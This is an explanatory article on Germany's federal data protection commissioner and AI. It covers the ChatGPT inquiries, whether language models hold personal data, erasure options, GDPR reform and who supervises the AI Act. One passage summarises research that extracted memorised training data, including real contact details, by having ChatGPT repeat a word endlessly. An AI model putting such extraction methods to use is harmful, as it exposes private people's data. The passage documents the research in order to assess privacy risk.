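# Germany's Federal Data Protection Commissioner (BfDI) on artificial intelligence, language models and the AI Act

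## The office, its powers and the ChatGPT inquiry of 2023

Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information supervises how federal authorities and a few kinds of company handle personal data. The abbreviation BfDI, from the German title, refers to both the commissioner and the authority in Bonn. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a tax file or a sentence about a named neighbour on a public website. The office dates from 1978 and has been an independent federal authority, outside the ministries, since 2016.

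Artificial intelligence concerns the BfDI for several reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text that are full of personal data. Federal agencies have begun to use AI on files about citizens. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk, and Germany had to choose an authority to enforce it. Successive commissioners have taken positions on all of these issues, but their power to act depends mostly on who is processing the data.

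### Powers and limits

The Bundestag, the federal parliament, elects the commissioner for five years on a proposal from the government, and the Federal President then appoints the person elected. A commissioner can serve a second term. No minister can give the commissioner instructions. According to the BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), the activity report for 2025, the authority had 386 employees at the end of that year and a budget of €47.4 million. It received 11,824 complaints and enquiries, almost as many as in the record year of 2018.

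The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has applied since May 2018, gives the BfDI its strongest powers. Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a statutory duty, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. Data subject rights allow people to see the data about them, have errors corrected or data erased, and object to its use. A supervisory authority can investigate, issue a reprimand, order changes or prohibit the processing. It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

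The BfDI took 129 supervisory measures in 2025, including reprimands, instructions and coercive penalties, and it fined one telecommunications provider a total of €45 million. German law does not allow it to fine public authorities, so it has to rely on orders, which federal bodies can challenge in court. In February 2023 Ulrich Kelber, commissioner from 2019 to 2024, ordered the government's press office to shut down its Facebook page. The press office sued, and in 2025 the administrative court in Cologne ruled against the BfDI.

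The office cannot issue orders in freedom of information cases. The BfDI describes a case in which people researching a tax scandal asked for a former minister's emails. The ministry said it no longer held them, and the federal IT centre that stored them said it had no right to release them. The commissioner thought this outcome was incompatible with the freedom of information law but could not change it.

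The BfDI's organisation chart largely reflects whom it supervises. The office has units for the tax administration, the foreign and interior ministries, the employment agencies and the statutory health insurers, and a division for the federal police forces, the intelligence services and the military. The chart also covers postal services, and special federal rules place telecommunications companies under the BfDI's supervision. One unit, in the general policy division, deals only with artificial intelligence, but this does not give the BfDI authority over AI companies.

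Section 40 of the Federal Data Protection Act puts private companies under the data protection authorities of the German states, unless a special rule applies. A firm that develops a chatbot is neither a federal body nor, in its main business, a telecommunications provider, so the state authorities supervise it. In his reply to Stirböck's parliamentary question *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2024), Hesse's interior minister Roman Poseck wrote that only the state's data protection commissioner checks companies there, orders corrections and imposes sanctions. Neither the state government nor the BfDI has a say in this.

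Two joint bodies coordinate the work of the data protection authorities. In the Data Protection Conference (Datenschutzkonferenz, DSK), the federal and state authorities adopt common resolutions and guidance. A DSK paper shows companies how the authorities read the law, but it does not bind a court, and any order still has to come from the one authority with jurisdiction. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) plays the same role for the national authorities of the EU, but it can also issue a binding decision when authorities cannot agree on a cross-border case. The BfDI represents Germany on the EDPB, with the head of a state authority as deputy, and also houses the contact point through which the state authorities deal with their European colleagues. The BfDI counted 4,631 procedural steps with German involvement in cross-border cases in 2025, up from 2,821 in 2022.

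Beyond Europe, the office works through international bodies that have no binding powers. It chairs the Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection in technology, which issued a working paper on large language models in 2024. It also belongs to the G7 roundtable of data protection authorities, which adopted a statement on generative AI in Tokyo in June 2023, and to the Global Privacy Assembly, their worldwide association, which passed a resolution on generative AI systems in October 2023.

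### ChatGPT in 2023

The first big test of the division between federal and state supervision came within months of the American company OpenAI releasing ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. At the end of the month the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. It objected to the leak, the lack of clear information about what OpenAI collected, and the lack of protection for minors. It also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train the model. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy. According to Verfassungsblog's *Squaring the Circle* (2023), the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply or face a fine. OpenAI added an age check and made other changes, and Italians could use ChatGPT again by 29 April.

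Journalists immediately asked whether Germany would also block ChatGPT. Kelber told the newspaper Handelsblatt, "In principle, such action is also possible in Germany," the American broadcaster VOA reported on 3 April. He added that it would fall under state jurisdiction. He outlined no plan for a block, and said that Germany had asked Italy for more information. Reports that Germany "could" block ChatGPT were therefore accurate only in the narrow sense that the GDPR permits such a measure, which Kelber's own office could not have ordered.

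"State jurisdiction" here meant the German states and their data protection authorities. TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release issued by the Thuringian authority on 14 April, said that ChatGPT and similar applications were a matter for the state authorities and that the DSK was coordinating a joint examination. Thuringia's commissioner, Lutz Hasse, declined to give a legal assessment before OpenAI had supplied information on its data sources, its algorithms and any transfers to third parties. In June, the Bundesregierung's *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2023), a reply to questions from the far-right AfD group in the Bundestag, also left any measure against OpenAI to the competent independent authorities. The AfD group had asked whether the government could block ChatGPT as the Italian government had done, but the decision in Italy had also come from an independent authority.

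Several state authorities, including those of Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate, began by sending OpenAI a questionnaire in April, which Schleswig-Holstein's authority published on 19 April, according to DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*. Marit Hansen, Schleswig-Holstein's commissioner, told reporters that the authorities expected answers by 11 June. In The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*, she said they wanted to know, among other things, whether OpenAI had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before especially risky processing.

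According to Stirböck's summary, the rest of the catalogue included questions about the lawfulness of the processing, data security, the protection of children, transfers of data out of the EU and the use of ChatGPT inside other companies' products. It also covered how people could exercise their rights, which is harder with a language model than with a database. Nobody can find and delete a particular person's entry in a trained model the way a clerk can with a customer record.

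OpenAI's replies raised further questions. Dieter Kugelmann, the commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate and head of the DSK's AI taskforce, drew up a second questionnaire, which several authorities sent in October, according to the law firm newsletter Loschelder (2023). Kugelmann's version had 79 questions. IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023) reported that it focused particularly on data that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin.

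The two rounds led to no public order against OpenAI. In June 2024 Stirböck, a liberal member of the Hessian parliament, asked how the state government assessed OpenAI's answers and what sanctions it planned. Poseck pointed to the independence of the state's data protection commissioner and gave no assessment. The reply was legally correct, but it gave the public no new information more than a year after the first letter.

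Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU establishment in one member state deals chiefly with the authority there. OpenAI had no EU establishment until 15 February 2024, so until then every authority in the Union could act against it separately, as Italy did. To prevent inconsistent decisions, the European Data Protection Board set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Rheinland-Palatinate DPA statement on request to OpenAI on ChatGPT's personal data*, the Rhineland-Palatinate authority stated that month that it had coordinated its request for information with the other German authorities and the taskforce. After OpenAI established itself in Ireland, the Irish authority took the lead for its subsequent processing, which left the German authorities less room to act separately.

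The taskforce published its report in May 2024 and called its views preliminary. It divided the processing into five stages: collecting training data, preparing them, training, handling users' prompts and the model's outputs, and further training on the prompts. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for the training. The taskforce neither accepted nor rejected this, since national investigations were still running. It listed safeguards that would help OpenAI's case, such as deleting or anonymising personal data before training and leaving out certain sources, like public social media profiles.

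The taskforce was firmer on some other points. OpenAI could not use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for personal data in prompts. Warning people that ChatGPT's answers may be wrong was also not enough. A warning helps with transparency, but the GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, and users tend to take ChatGPT's output about a person as fact. The taskforce did not explain how a probabilistic text generator could meet that requirement. Its report gave the authorities a common reading of the law but left open the hardest question, whether the training had been lawful.

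The BfDI had a real but indirect role. It could help shape the common position in the DSK and the EDPB, and advise parliament. In a written statement to the Bundestag on generative AI, the BfDI under Kelber said its tasks included assessing potentially disruptive technologies. It promised to take the perspective of the people affected, beginning with those whose data are used for training. But it had no power to send OpenAI a binding order, even though it was the federal authority and the one the press naturally called.

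### Three commissioners

Kelber, a computer scientist and former Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, ran the office like a strict auditor. He had long complained that ministries sent him draft laws late and then ignored his comments, as heise's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner wants to focus on AI, security and health* recalled when his successor started. One of his later activity reports used a traffic-light system to rate progress on the previous year's recommendations, and rated all of them red.

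The governing coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Liberals had promised in 2021 to strengthen the office considerably, but it did not give Kelber a second term and had no successor ready when his first ended in early January 2024. German law lets a departing commissioner carry on for at most six months. The cabinet proposed Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor in Bonn, on 8 May, and the Bundestag elected her on 16 May. Kelber was still in office on 25 June, the date of the BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2024), a submission to a Bundestag committee on data policy. Specht-Riemenschneider took up the post on 3 September, when the Federal President handed over her certificate of appointment. From early January until then, the office had a caretaker or no commissioner, while Germany was starting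 to argue over who should enforce the AI Act.

On her first day, Specht-Riemenschneider said that she did not want to be confined to the role of naysayer and that her office should show how a project could work within the law. She chose health, AI and security as her main subjects. In the same appearance, heise reported, she raised the question, which the authorities could not yet answer, of what should happen to an AI system trained on unlawfully collected data. Colleagues discussed this as a "risk of infection", because the original breach might carry over to every later use of the system.

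In the interview that opens the BfDI's report on 2025, the Commissioner argued that transparency, purpose limitation (the rule that data gathered for one purpose must not be used for another) and accountability date from the data protection law of fifty years ago and were devised for very different kinds of data processing. She saw this as a reason to look for solutions, not to treat a useful technology as disreputable. Her office ran a public consultation on language models in 2025 and used the results for guidance to federal agencies.

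The most concrete product of this approach is ReguLab, a test programme that she set up in 2025 and opened in early 2026. Federal bodies, research institutions and companies can apply with a data-driven technology that raises a basic, unresolved question of data protection law. The office favours projects whose answers will be useful to others. Selected participants agree with the office on a plan with goals and a timetable. Over several months, the office follows the technology and assesses it legally as it develops, then publishes a report that other developers can use. The first round concerns health. Participants get early and fairly dependable advice, but the programme, as the office describes it, does not suspend any rules for them. Because it is open to companies that the BfDI does not supervise, its conclusions may influence a state authority without binding it.

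According to the same report, advisory and information visits rose from 150 in 2024 to 183 in 2025, while the number of inspections stayed about level. Formal complaints under the GDPR, however, more than doubled in two years, from 2,513 to 5,329. This increase makes it harder for the office to spend more of its time advising, as it wants to, and Specht-Riemenschneider responded with a central complaints unit.

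The office's annual reports also show how its work on AI moved from general principles to routine business. The report for 2019 covered a year in which the DSK's Hambach Declaration set out seven general requirements for AI and there was no AI Act to apply. The report for 2025 has a chapter on putting the AI Act into practice in Germany, among the year's main developments, and another on legal certainty for AI, among the office's advisory work.

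Specht-Riemenschneider gave up the post early for health reasons and stayed until 30 September 2026, according to MLex's *Hennemann elected as Germany's new data protection commissioner* (2026). The Bundestag had elected Moritz Hennemann on 25 June, and he took office on 1 October, according to Kulbatzki (2026) in *Neuer Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter*. Hennemann, born in 1985, was a professor of civil and information law in Freiburg and was nominated by the conservative CDU/CSU. Politicians had often held the office before 2024, as Rath (2026) noted in *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter*, so two academics in a row is something of a departure. Dachwitz (2026), in *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*, described him as an advocate of business-oriented data protection. The coalition agreement between the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats had raised the idea of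 adding "data use" to the commissioner's title.

At his first press conference, on 6 October 2026, Hennemann named his priorities as the country's digital sovereignty, the modernisation of the state, and keeping ahead of leaps in technology. He said he would be neither especially hard nor especially lax, but balanced. Dachwitz (2026), in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*, also noted that he kept many of his predecessor's positions, including her constitutional objections to the planned reform of the intelligence services and her openness to moving the supervision of business to the federal level. Hennemann reminded the journalists that, for now, this supervision lies mostly with the states. He welcomed the debate over the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposals of November 2025 to amend the GDPR and other digital laws, and hoped it would clear up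 the legal uncertainty over training AI on personal data.

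## Whether language models contain personal data, and what law should govern their training

The legal uncertainty over training starts with how developers collect text for a language model. They mostly scrape it, which means copying web pages automatically and in bulk. Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Text on this scale is full of names, addresses, court reports and forum posts about neighbours. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, the BfDI officials Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) consider it very hard to remove every reference to a person, and conclude that in case of doubt one has to assume some remain.

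In training, software turns each token into a list of numbers. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the software adjusts billions of other numbers, the weights, to improve the predictions. The finished model consists of these weights, so nobody can open it and read the training texts. But the weights can make one continuation so likely that the model outputs a passage or a fact from those texts. This is called memorisation, a term the BfDI uses for reproduction in substance as well as word for word.

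Researchers have repeatedly extracted such data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose work the two officials cite, found in 2022 that larger models memorise more, and that text repeated many times in the training data is more readily memorised. A year later Carlini and another team told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it started outputting training text instead, including real contact details.

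If a language model's weights count as personal data, merely storing the model is processing under the GDPR. Every company or agency that keeps a copy then needs a legal basis, and people can request access, correction or erasure for data in the model itself. If the weights are not personal data, the GDPR still covers the training, the prompts and the outputs, but not the stored model.

The BfDI had worked on a simpler version of this problem in 2020, when it held a public consultation on anonymisation, mainly in telecommunications. It concluded that anonymising data is itself processing and so needs a legal basis. It also accepted that anonymity need not be absolute, as long as re-identifying people would take disproportionate effort. A phone company can test a table of location data against that standard by trying to match rows to customers, but this method doesn't work on a language model,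 which doesn't store data in rows.

### Hamburg's thesis and the European answer

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model stores no personal data. The paper first explains that a typical tokeniser splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also appear in many other words. The model records that in some contexts "Mü" is more often followed by "ller" than by "he", which would form "Mühe" (German for "effort"). In the authority's view, this is information about the German language, not about a woman called Mia Müller.

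The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data because each points to a particular person or to that person's circumstances. The Hamburg authority found no such targeted link in tokens or in the mathematical relationships between them, though it acknowledged that the court had not yet ruled on language models.

The obvious objection is that personal data can be extracted from a model. Hamburg replied that the court counts only means of identification that are legal and do not take disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, as well as the original training data to check that the output is not a coincidence or an invention. One research team had put the cost of its attack at $200, but Hamburg pointed out that this covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison.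 Deliberately getting around a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

Hamburg's position favors anyone who uses a model. A company can keep a model on its server without data protection law applying. If the developer trained it unlawfully, the developer is responsible and the company can still use it. Training must comply with data protection law, and people keep their full rights over prompts and outputs.

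The argument from tokens is the weaker of the two. Hardly anyone would claim that "ller" is personal data, any more than a single letter in a paper file is. The dispute is about what the weights produce together, and if a short prompt reliably returns a private person's address, it is hard to describe that as a fact about the German language. The argument from effort is stronger, but it depends on how difficult attacks are at a given time, so an easier attack would undermine it.

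Other authorities disagreed with Hamburg within months. In October 2024 Baden-Württemberg's authority said that a person may be identifiable even when a system represents data as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Providers therefore have to assess whether third parties could obtain personal data as output.

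On 17 December 2024, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB (2024) held that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities must examine each claim of anonymity individually. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both assessments must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

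The EDPB accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interest as the legal basis for training if it passes a three-step test. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* mentions a conversational assistant and better cybersecurity as the board's examples of services that could qualify. Authorities should also ask whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, which depends partly on whether the data were public.

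The opinion also dealt with models that a developer had trained unlawfully, as CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* summarises. If the developer later uses a model that contains personal data, the authority must examine whether the missing legal basis for training makes that use unlawful too. If another company uses the model, it must first appropriately check how the developer trained it. The breach has no effect on the model's later operation only if the model is truly anonymous. This partly answers Specht-Riemenschneider's question, raised on her first day, about a "risk of infection". It is also stricter than Hamburg's position, which had cleared the second company altogether.

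The BfDI has sided with the EDPB. When it opened its consultation on AI models in July 2025, the BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data. Bortnikov and Gosten later said that the "always anonymous" position contradicts Opinion 28/2024. They linked "never anonymous" to a strict technical reading, which leaves case-by-case assessment as the approach closest to the EDPB's. They said this in a presentation, not a formal decision. It does not bind Hamburg's data protection authority, so a Hamburg company and a federal agency could receive different answers about the same model.

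### The consultation of 2025

The BfDI collected submissions from 10 July to 31 August 2025. Specht-Riemenschneider said she needed the help of providers and researchers to avoid unrealistic and unclear rules. The seven questions covered when a model might be anonymous, how to prevent memorisation, how high the risk of extraction is, and how to meet requests for access, correction or erasure. Of the 30 submissions the office evaluated, more than half came from business associations and companies, and the rest came from academics, lawyers, public bodies, civil society and private individuals.

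Five respondents, one sixth of the total, thought a language model is never anonymous, and another five thought it always is. The other two thirds wanted the answer to depend on the risk in each case. Public bodies took both extreme positions. One treated language models as not anonymous in principle, because it thought the conditions for anonymity could hardly be met in practice. Another considered a model a mathematical abstraction and therefore anonymous by nature.

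Bitkom (2025), the association of Germany's digital industry, supported the EDPB's emphasis on how likely re-identification is. This approach suits companies, since a firm can argue that the risk is minimal when only a few employees have access to a model. D64 (2025), an association that works on digital policy, wrote that developers systematically neglect the available safeguards. It pointed to a case in which Meta defended training on its users' data partly by saying that it removed selected identifying details. The higher regional court in Cologne refused in May 2025 to stop that training.

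Respondents disagreed more sharply about the risk of extraction, which 37% considered real or high and 27% considered low. Some in the second group argued that models only reveal data about public figures. Another 16% thought technical and organisational measures reduce the risk, 11% said it varies, and 9% denied that the extracted text is personal data, arguing that the model generates it anew.

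These figures count the opinions of people and organisations that chose to respond, many with a commercial interest in the answer. They do not measure how much any model leaks. The BfDI had asked partly because existing studies mostly dealt with memorisation in general rather than with personal data.

Testers can check a model for personal data, within limits. They can simulate attacks or write prompts designed to draw out personal details. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a certain record was in the training data. Another method calculates how likely a model is to reproduce a target text within a set number of attempts. In the part of the presentation on such methods, a third of the answers rated the remaining risk as extremely low, while 28% thought the tests say little about anonymity and another 28% thought no tool finds every risk. The sceptics have a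 point, because a test that extracts nothing shows only that those attempts failed.

To reduce memorisation, respondents suggested removing duplicates and identifying details from the training text, and using differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. For data subject rights, 76% favoured system-level measures, meaning controls on the model's inputs and outputs. Only 4%, almost certainly a single submission, thought machine unlearning was usable.

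### Erasing a false statement

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells its users that a certain teacher was convicted of fraud, and she asks the company that runs it to erase the statement. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. HmbBfDI discussed a very similar case and concluded that someone in her position can demand access, correction and, where applicable, erasure for the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. Under the EDPB's test, her claim may also extend to the model if it contains data about her. Either way, the company has three main technical options.

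The developer could delete the text behind the claim from the training data and train the model again. This is the most thorough remedy, but also by far the most expensive, so no developer will do it for every request. There may also be no such text to delete. The model may have invented the conviction by combining her name with stories about other people, in which case the new model may make the same mistake. Retraining also wouldn't change copies of the old model that others have downloaded.

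The company may not have the training data. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, distinguishes between pre-trained models, which learn from huge and varied collections of text, and fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. If the false claim comes from the company's own fine-tuning data, the company can correct the data and repeat the fine-tuning, which is a much smaller step than pre-training. If the claim comes from the pre-training, the company depends on the developer to correct it.

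Machine unlearning is meant to change a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This would avoid retraining, but researchers are still testing it, and it is hardly possible at present to find where a model encodes a particular person. One respondent to the BfDI compared the problem to removing Mickey Mouse, since a developer can remove every official picture of the character but copies and references remain. The link between the teacher's name and fraud could likewise remain in wordings that nobody thought to test. Changing the weights can also damage the model's other abilities.

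An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks the statement. The company can install one quickly and at little cost, which explains why most respondents preferred this kind of measure. Bortnikov and Gosten recorded it both as the only practicable option at present and as treating the symptoms. The filter leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who runs a copy without it will still get the false answer. A misspelt name or a question in another language may also get past it. If the company blocks the teacher's name entirely, users lose true information about her and about everyone who shares her name. The filter also needs her name to work, so the company has to keep processing data about her to suppress other data about her.

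The most realistic course is to filter now and remove any source text before the next training run. That gives the teacher some protection, though not full erasure.

### Changing the law

*DSGVO-Reform*, a resolution of 12 December 2025 by the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, called for new legal bases for AI in the GDPR. These should cover scraping (including of sensitive data), the reuse of existing data to build specialised internal models, and the operation of models that have memorised personal data. The last legal basis would have been unnecessary under the 2024 thesis of Hamburg's authority, which belongs to the DSK.

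In return, the DSK wanted explicit prohibitions and a duty to tell people when an AI system processes their data. It conceded that correction, erasure and objection may take disproportionate effort in some cases, such as when a language model would have to be completely retrained. In those cases, it wanted the legislature to look for safeguards that work equally well or compensate people for the right they cannot exercise. The DSK did not specify what such a safeguard would be, which is the most important point for the teacher. The resolution is also only a request to the EU's legislature and does not change the law that authorities apply now.

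The DSK was responding to the European Commission's Digital Omnibus. One part of the proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for one holder just because someone else could identify the person. A company running a language model could then have argued that it has no means of identifying anyone from the model's weights. Another part would have written into the GDPR that AI developers and operators may rely on legitimate interest.

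Specht-Riemenschneider supported clear rules on AI training, but wanted the law to treat training in the public interest differently from commercial training. She opposed redefining personal data through a shortened procedure, because the definition determines where the whole GDPR applies. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, also objected to the new definition in a joint opinion of 11 February 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

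The member states largely accepted the objection. Their position, agreed in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes. However, a new Article 88bis would allow AI training on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent but with a right to object. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that providers often rely on legitimate interest already and that the article would settle the dispute over this practice.

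Critics expect it to do much more. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". His group reads the article as automatically presuming that a company's interest in AI prevails, with no substantial new safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Article 6 of the GDPR, which contains the balancing of interests, would remain the legal basis. The disagreement is therefore about whether that balancing would still be a real test. The right to object works well before training, but afterwards it meets the same obstacles as the teacher's request for erasure.

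Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia also had doubts, arguing that a special rule for AI breaks with the GDPR's principle of not regulating individual technologies, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. noyb wrote that the text had German support, while Rudl reported that Germany voted against it together with Austria and Estonia. Germany had been pressing for more deregulation, including an exemption from the GDPR for certain companies, associations and individuals, so its vote against the text was hardly a defence of stricter rules on training.

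Two weeks before the Council's decision, Hennemann expressed "great understanding" for reforming the GDPR after ten years and wanted it to become easier to understand and apply, according to *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*. He also hoped for legal certainty on AI training. That hope is compatible with his predecessor's position, but it does not show whether he shares her distinction between public-interest and commercial training.

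As of December 2026, the changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. Only the part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act is in force, since July. The European Parliament expects to settle its position on the rest in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiations with the Council and Commission. Of Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. The Council of the EU (2026) noted that the EU's heads of state and government had called in March for agreement on all pending Omnibus packages by the end of 2026. The data protection part will miss that date. For now, a developer who trains on personal data in Germany has to justify it under the existing GDPR, and the authorities use Opinion 28/2024 as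 their common guide.

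## Who supervises the AI Act in Germany

A developer who satisfies the GDPR may still have to comply with the AI Act, which regulates AI systems mainly as products. Apart from its outright bans, the act is strictest on high-risk systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as policing, hiring or credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Every member state must name market surveillance authorities, which check whether systems comply and can order changes or take a system off the market. The data protection authorities had wanted this role since 2021, but in Germany they mostly did not get it.

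### Demands during the negotiations

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft restricted live face recognition by the police in public places but allowed it for several purposes, such as finding missing children. In June, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor called in a joint opinion for a general ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces, whether by face, gait, voice or other biometric signals. They argued that people could no longer expect anonymity in public. To find one suspect, the software must scan everyone who walks past. Kelber also called for a ban on biometric identification in public places.

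The negotiators rejected a complete ban. The final act prohibits live identification by the police except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious cases. It classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk, so they are legal under certain conditions. Much therefore depended on who would check that the conditions were met.

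The joint opinion also recommended that the national data protection authorities supervise the whole act. The final text names them as supervisors only for a group of especially sensitive systems, in Article 74(8), and even there it allows an alternative.

### The contest over supervision

In May 2024 the DSK proposed the BfDI and the state authorities as Germany's market surveillance authorities, except in some sectors, including motor vehicles, finance and critical infrastructure. According to heise's *Germany's data protection authorities also want to enforce the AI Act*, the DSK cited its members' experience with complaints, advice and European cooperation. These authorities were already responsible whenever an AI system processed personal data, so companies would get advice and supervision from a single source. Under this plan the BfDI would also have represented Germany on the new European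 AI board.

In a July 2024 statement, the EDPB supported data protection authorities' bids to become supervisors under the AI Act. It recommended them for the sensitive systems in Article 74(8) and asked governments to consider them for most other high-risk uses too.

German experts were already leaning towards the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. At a Bundestag hearing in May 2024, described in heise's *AI regulation*, Robert Kilian of the German AI Association said that only a central authority could supervise consistently across the country. The regulatory expert Lajla Fetic considered either the Bundesnetzagentur or the DSK generally suitable, but had doubts about data protection authorities because the AI Act is primarily a product safety law. David Roth-Isigkeit, a law professor in Speyer, warned that combining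 a central authority with sectoral state authorities would be unconstitutional "mixed administration".

The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 without passing a law, and Germany missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, complained in Datenschutz Hamburg's *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025) that companies and public bodies had no official contact for questions about the act. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch pointed out that there was also no authority to receive complaints from people affected by violations of the act's bans on certain uses of AI, which had applied since February 2025.

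The new government's digital ministry then drafted a law that made the Bundesnetzagentur the default authority, with an independent chamber inside the agency for the sensitive systems. Giving the BfDI supervision of these systems had been under discussion. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute for the digital society, the ministry said it decided against this because it wanted to avoid splitting responsibilities between authorities and thought the data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation.

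The state data protection authorities protested on 4 September 2025. In their *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), Berlin's commissioner Meike Kamp called the plan a massive weakening of fundamental rights. She argued that EU law had already given the task to the data protection authorities and that the German legislature could not reassign it. The Startup Association's chairwoman, Verena Pausder, replied that Germany needed strong central supervision, not "a federal confusion of competencies".

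The BfDI did not sign the protest. A second article in the same series, heise's *AI regulation* of September 2025, reported that the office's spokesperson could not immediately say why, so this does not prove that Specht-Riemenschneider supported the draft. On 10 October, the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) took up the states' criticism in a statement. It objected that its members would remain responsible for data protection in the systems that the Bundesnetzagentur would now also supervise, creating the double structures the government wanted to avoid. The DSK can adopt positions without unanimity, so the statement does not show the BfDI's own view either.

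Both sides promised to prevent duplication, and each was right about different systems. A police database search or an asylum procedure always involves personal data, and a data protection authority already has to examine it, so adding a second supervisor is hard to justify on efficiency grounds. AI that controls a lift or sorts components in a factory may not use personal data, and experience with product testing is more useful for supervising it. Companies that sell across Germany also had good reason to fear that each state would interpret the act differently, since Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg disagreed strongly about language models. The AI association KI Bundesverband accordingly welcomed the central contact point as a benefit for start-ups and small firms in particular.

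### What the KI-MIG decides

The Bundestag passed the law implementing the AI Act on 11 June 2026, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved it on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The law's main part, the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible unless the law assigns the task to another authority, as it often does. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, existing product authorities continue to supervise their products, and state law determines who supervises the media. The Bundesnetzagentur itself covers areas such as education, critical infrastructure and the management of workers. It is also the single contact point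 for companies and citizens, and it receives and forwards complaints about any AI system, so a different authority may make the decision.

The independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur supervises high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. This includes biometric systems used for these purposes, while the agency itself supervises other high-risk biometric systems. The chamber's three members are the agency's president and two vice-presidents, and they decide by majority. The chamber reports to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027. It is not allowed to review whether the police met the legal conditions for using a biometric search in an individual case.

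Article 74(8), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, requires a member state to assign supervision of these systems either to its data protection authorities or to "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions". Those conditions come from the EU's data protection directive for police and justice, which requires complete independence. Kamp's claim that EU law had left Germany no choice is therefore too strong, but a chamber that is independent only in name would not qualify.

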